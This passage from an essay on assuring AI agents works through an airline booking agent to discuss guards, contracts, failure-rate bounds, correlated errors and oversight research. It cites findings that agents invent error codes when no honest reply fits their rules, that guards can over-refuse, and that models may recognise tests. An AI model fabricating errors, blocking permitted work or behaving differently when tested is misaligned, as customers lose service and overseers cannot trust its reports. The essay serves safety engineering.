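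The agent also needs permission to hand cases over. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from researchers at JPMorgan Chase, found that agents invent things such as error codes when no honest reply satisfies all their rules, for example when a system fails and the prompt forbids them to redirect the customer. But the agent shouldn't hand over every doubtful case, because *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) warns that constant requests for approval train people to approve without checking. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting how often a robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, because a robot that constantly stops may be safe but is not useful.

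### A strike

Suppose airport security staff go on strike. The flights are still on schedule, but many passengers can't reach them and ask to rebook for another day at no charge. The airline's written policy doesn't cover this. The gate still enforces both properties, but the agent can turn away thousands of customers by applying rules written for other situations.

The airline might have 3,000 conversations on an ordinary day. A guard that refuses 5% of them creates 150 handovers, or 25 hours of work at ten minutes each. On the day of the strike, the airline has 10,000 conversations, 6,000 of them about the strike. If the guard detects 94% of these, staff receive about 5,800 handovers, including false alarms, which would take more than 120 people working eight-hour shifts. If it detects only 18%, staff receive about 1,300 handovers, but the agent handles about 4,900 strike requests alone.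 A better guard therefore makes the queue longer, as in San Francisco, unless the airline has planned for many handovers at once.

The airline's operations staff can set a "disruption" flag for the airports and dates affected by the strike, and ordinary code can check every booking against it. This is a domain limit like the one for rain, and it works even when the customer never mentions the strike, provided that somebody sets the flag promptly.

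For flagged bookings, the agent could stop making changes, record the request and tell the customer when to expect an answer. While the customer waits, the right to cancel within 24 hours of booking may expire, or the last seat on another flight may sell. The airline should therefore treat a request as made when the agent recorded it, and staff should deal first with the passengers whose flights leave soonest.

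Once managers decide what stranded passengers may do, they can add a strike rule to the written policy. That changes a fixed input, so engineers have to update the gate and verify it again before the agent uses the new rule. They also need a new sample that includes conversations about the strike, because people who fear missing a flight may respond to a confirmation request differently from people who are changing their plans.

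## Joining the evidence into one claim about the deployed system

The airline now has a proof about its gate, a count of clean test conversations, a guard against unfamiliar requests and a record of its fixed inputs. Its managers can't work out from any one of these how often the deployed agent will make a booking change that it shouldn't. To estimate that, the airline has to combine proofs with percentages, each of which holds only under its own assumptions.

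### Promises that depend on other promises

Engineers combine such results through assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part of the system has a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee. If the assumption holds, the part delivers the guarantee. Three contracts are enough for the basic-economy property:

- Provided that only the airline's tools write to the database, a lookup returns the booking's true cabin class.
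- Provided that the lookup is right, the gate passes on no flight change for a basic-economy booking.
- Provided that only the gate holds the booking system's password, no flight changes unless the gate has passed on the call.

An engineer who replaces one part has to check only that the new part satisfies the old part's contract. If it does, the proofs about the other parts still hold.

Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. The gate decides correctly if the records are right, and the records stay right if the gate decides correctly. Both could then go wrong together without breaking either contract. The order of events rules this out, provided somebody checks that the records are right at the start. The gate then decides the first call correctly, so the records are still right when it decides the second, and so on.

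### A proposal with three layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents built on language models, using guarantees that hold with some probability instead of always. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. In the paper's example, a carer tells a robot to visit three residents and bring water if they need it. A user layer first compares the robot's plan with the instructions and the rules of the home. An operational layer then uses the sensors to decide whether conditions are within the operating domain, and a functional layer limits speed and force while the robot moves.

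The robot's safety depends on all three guarantees holding. With illustrative failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, the chance that at least one guarantee fails is at most 23%, so the robot is safe at least 77% of the time. This bound holds however the failures are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

The sum counts a run twice if two layers fail in it. Bensalem and colleagues therefore offer a second bound, which adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together. With 2% for each of the three pairs, it gives 83%. This is an upper bound on safety, although they call it a lower bound. A run in which all three layers fail is subtracted three times and added back three times, so the formula counts it as safe. The paper's exact calculation from the same figures gives 82.6%, which is below 83%. The plain sum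 does give a lower bound, so an operator should use that instead.

### Are the layers required?

Bensalem and colleagues also argue that any adequate design must have these three layers. They start from three requirements. The system must check a plan against the rules before it observes the world, because physical actions often can't be undone. It can check the operating domain only after it has sensor readings, and movement only while the robot is moving. According to their proof, a design with fewer layers either violates a requirement or contains all three layers under another name.

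This suits the robot better than the booking agent. A flight change is a single database transaction, so there is no movement to monitor. The gate can read the cabin class and apply the rule in one step, and reading the class first is harmless because a lookup changes nothing. The order of the layers doesn't fit either, because consent belongs to the user layer but the customer gives it only after the agent has looked up the booking and listed the details.

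The words "under another name" also make the claim hard to refute, because any single component that worked would count as three hidden ones. The proposal is more useful as advice to check each condition as soon as the necessary information exists, and to measure each check separately so that an auditor can see which one failed.

### A number for the airline

For the airline, a harmful action is a booking change that breaks the written policy, that the customer did not agree to, or that is plainly wrong in a situation the written policy doesn't cover. If the guard notices that a conversation has left the verified context, the agent hands it to a person and changes nothing. That leaves three routes to harm:

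P(harmful action) ≤ P(undetected exit from the context) + P(harmful call allowed within the context) + P(gate or tool fails)

The next table uses invented figures for an airline with 3,000 conversations a day.

| Route to harm | Invented figures | Per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected exit | 50 in 10,000 leave the context and the guard misses 80% of them | 40 |
| Harmful call allowed within the context | No violation in 30,000 test conversations | 1 |
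| Gate or tool fails | One faulty release every two years, unnoticed for a day | 14 |
| Total | | 55 |

The total is about one conversation in 180 (55 in every 10,000), or roughly 6,000 a year. Undetected exits account for almost three quarters of it. A guard that missed 40% of exits instead of 80% would reduce the 55 by 20, and noticing a faulty release within an hour would reduce it by 13. Another 30,000 clean test conversations would reduce it by only half a case. The agent's reading of consent, which the airline has measured most carefully, now contributes least to the total.

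The true rate could be much lower, because the sum counts every missed exit as harmful. The gate still enforces the basic-economy rule outside the context, and many of these conversations will end without a change to a booking. To find out how many do harm, staff could review 10,000 conversations that the guard accepted, which would include about 40 missed exits. If two of the 40 ended in a harmful action, the estimate for the first term would fall from 40 to 2, and faulty releases would dominate the sum. But with only 40 cases, the true share of missed exits that do harm could still be about 15%, which would make the first term 6.

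The average also doesn't show that the harm is concentrated in time. A faulty release affects 3,000 conversations on one day and none for the rest of the two years, so the airline needs a way to reverse thousands of changes at once.

Only the middle term is a 95% limit from the 3/n rule, and the others are estimates. Even if all three were 95% limits, each would have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the airline could be only 85% confident in the total. For 95% confidence overall, each limit needs about 98.3%, which raises the number of clean test conversations from 30,000 to about 41,000. The first two terms describe ordinary customers, so the total doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve.

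### When failures share a cause

Adding failure rates is correct when any one failure can cause harm. Where one layer backs up another, both must fail to cause harm, and multiplying their failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose the airline has a second model check the first one's reading of each reply, and each model mistakes a refusal for consent once in 1,000 refusals. If their errors are independent, both models will make this mistake on about one refusal in a million.

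Now suppose that 1% of refusals are ambiguous, and that each model misreads 10% of these and none of the clear ones. Each model still makes one mistake in 1,000. But because their mistakes all fall on the same ambiguous refusals, both models fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of refusals, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product of their error rates. If the second model is a copy that makes exactly the same mistakes, the rate is one in 1,000 and the second check catches no additional mistakes.

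Let f₁(x) and f₂(x) be the chances that each model misreads reply x, with averages p₁ and p₂. If the models' errors on any given reply are independent, then

P(both fail) = average of f₁(x) · f₂(x) = p₁p₂ + covariance of f₁ and f₂.

The covariance is positive when the same replies tend to be hard for both models. Multiplying p₁ by p₂ is right only if the covariance is zero. Without evidence about the covariance, the operator can safely claim only the smaller of p₁ and p₂.

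Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call the multiplication simplistic. They see no feasible way to confirm that two systems fail independently, for the same reason that testing cannot confirm extremely low failure rates. Some situations are hard for every system. In San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the person several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a case. Using two different language models helps only partly, because leading models share much of their training data, as Bensalem and colleagues note.

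Different pieces of evidence can also be wrong for the same reason. If the same employee writes the gate's rules and the test grader, one misreading of the written policy can lead the gate to allow a forbidden call and the grader to miss the violation. Two people who interpret the policy independently are less likely to make the same mistake, though an ambiguous sentence could still mislead both.

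### What the airline still has to trust

The airline's trusted base has four main parts besides the gate's code and the program that verifies it:

- **The written property.** The basic-economy property permits upgrading first and changing the flight afterwards. If the airline didn't intend that, a correct proof protects the wrong rule.
- **The translation into rules.** *NOMOS* produced rules that no agent could satisfy, and one that blocked permitted upgrades. A proof about the gate would not reveal either mistake.
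- **The tool code.** The cancellation tool must cancel the booking named in the call and no other.
- **The record of fixed inputs.** The prompt, tools and versions in the record must be the ones in use.

Better proof tools make this list more important. In *Safeguarded AI*, a British research plan revised in May 2026, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as software does more of the proving. People will need to read them closely. A company that receives a proof from someone else also needs evidence that the proof is about the system it is running.

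*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes tying each human approval to the versions the reviewer saw. If the rules, the component or the input changes before the action, the approval lapses. The paper also warns against letting good results compensate for bad ones. In 174 constructed cases involving a coding agent, a rule that added up weighted risk signals allowed 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. Setting the threshold no higher than the smallest weight fixes this, because any single failed check then stops the action.

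Neither rule can account for a danger that no check covers. Zabolotnii had another company's model write 124 further cases without seeing the checks. The strict rule, which requires every check to pass, and the corrected scoring rule each allowed 35 of the 79 harmful actions in these cases. The cases are synthetic, so this result doesn't estimate a real failure rate, but it shows why an outsider should look for missing checks.

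### Small guards for small domains

Bloomfield and Rushby would put as little of the AI as possible in the trusted base. They consider it currently infeasible to show that a learned component has no faults, so they would surround it with simpler components that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. For example, an AI system can fly an unmanned aircraft while a conventional navigation system checks that the aircraft stays inside a permitted region and overrides the AI at the boundary.

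This works less well when the guard needs AI to perceive the world. A guard for a self-driving car can check a manoeuvre perfectly and still allow a collision if the car's model of its surroundings omits a pedestrian. The airline's gate has the same problem because it needs a language model to recognise consent.

Simple guards can also be crude. A car that brakes hard at every doubtful object is safe but unpleasant. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest very small operating domains, or micro-ODDs, each with its own guard. Radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a motorway needs cameras that see further and a guard that adjusts speed. Another component has to recognise the current domain, and engineers have to verify it too.

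The airline could divide its cancellations in this way. One gate would handle bookings made within the last 24 hours, another would handle flights the airline had cancelled, and staff would take the rest at first. Ordinary code can use a timestamp and a flight status to tell these cases apart, so the airline would not need a model to choose the gate.

A narrow purpose also makes it easier to list what can go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers can predict the hazards of a specific function from what it does and where it runs. For a general model, engineers would have to consider every job anyone might give it.

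Confidence from a proof also reduces the amount of testing needed afterwards. With no other information, a system that has run for n hours without a failure has about an even chance of running for another n hours without one. But if engineers are already 95% confident, from examining the design, that the system has no faults, results cited by Bloomfield and Rushby imply that the same n hours make another 10n failure-free hours likely. A system that needs 100,000 safe hours in its first year would then need only 10,000 hours of testing. The airline could use this argument for its gate, but it has no comparable grounds for confidence in the model's reading of consent.

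### Safeguarded AI and its gatekeeper

A British government research agency, ARIA, has tried to get much stronger guarantees. In the original plan, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed building a "gatekeeper" for a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid. The work had three parts:

1. AI models and human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, together with a safety specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.
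2. AI models search for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a verified checker confirms the proof.
3. A training process, which might use pruning or distillation, turns a powerful general model into a controller that is easier to verify.

This is the most ambitious form of specialisation, because the proof would cover the controller's effects on the world as well as its calls to tools. The plan was to demonstrate it in at least one narrow domain and have an organisation run such a system in production.

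ARIA has since cancelled the £18 million award for the machine-learning work and put the money into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann attributes this to general models progressing faster than expected, and adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £59 million for the whole programme, including £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids.

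The page describes no working gatekeeper. The project closest to the original aim is on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and begun working with industrial partners. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so a demonstration may still come. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative, and so far ARIA has not shown otherwise. The airline's gate is much less demanding, because its rules refer to a few database fields and require no model of how customers behave.

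### Assurance of a general model

The current argument for a general model's safety is very different. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, could lead to catastrophe. It argues through a chain of verbal estimates. For example, severe misalignment that appears everywhere and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely", and if it exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists possible shared causes of error. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, its estimate of their hidden capabilities and its assessment of their alignment could both be wrong.

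Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low in July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

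Anthropic has a much harder question to answer than the airline because it has to consider every route to catastrophe open to a capable model with access to its internal systems, while the airline considers a few kinds of booking change. An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities also gets weaker as models become more capable, whereas the proof about the airline's gate still holds if the model changes, provided that the new model can't reach the gate's code or password. The proof doesn't show that the model is aligned, and the airline would need a different argument if it gave the agent access to other systems.

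### The cost of many narrow systems

A company with 40 narrow agents, each with a new version every month, would need 40 × 12 × 30,000, or 14.4 million, test conversations a year to keep every limit at one in 10,000. At a hypothetical ten cents each, the conversations would cost $1.44 million, excluding grading, writing rules and proofs. A single round of tests on one general agent would provide little evidence about any of the 40 jobs, though it looks much cheaper.

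Contracts reduce some of the repetition because forty agents can share one verified gate program with different rules, but the company still has to measure failure rates for each new model. It can also match the effort to the possible harm. An agent that only answers questions about baggage and can't change a booking might need a limit of one error in 1,000 conversations, which takes 3,000 conversations without an error to support.

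Users may still prefer the general agent. Bensalem and colleagues concede that their architecture does not guarantee usefulness, and that a sufficiently cautious layer could block every action. Dalrymple expected the objection that the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead, and planned to answer it with a production deployment. ARIA has not reported one, so the objection remains unanswered.

Customers can ask an AI assistant to use the airline's website for them, and employees who find the booking agent too restrictive may give a general agent their own login. Both routes avoid the airline's rules if those rules apply only to its own agent. The airline should therefore enforce the basic-economy rule inside the booking system, where it applies to every caller. Consent is harder to enforce there, because the booking system can't tell whether a customer approved a cancellation or their assistant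 assumed they had. The airline could send a confirmation request directly to the customer's phone and wait for them to tap "yes". Its own agent would also no longer need to interpret a reply.
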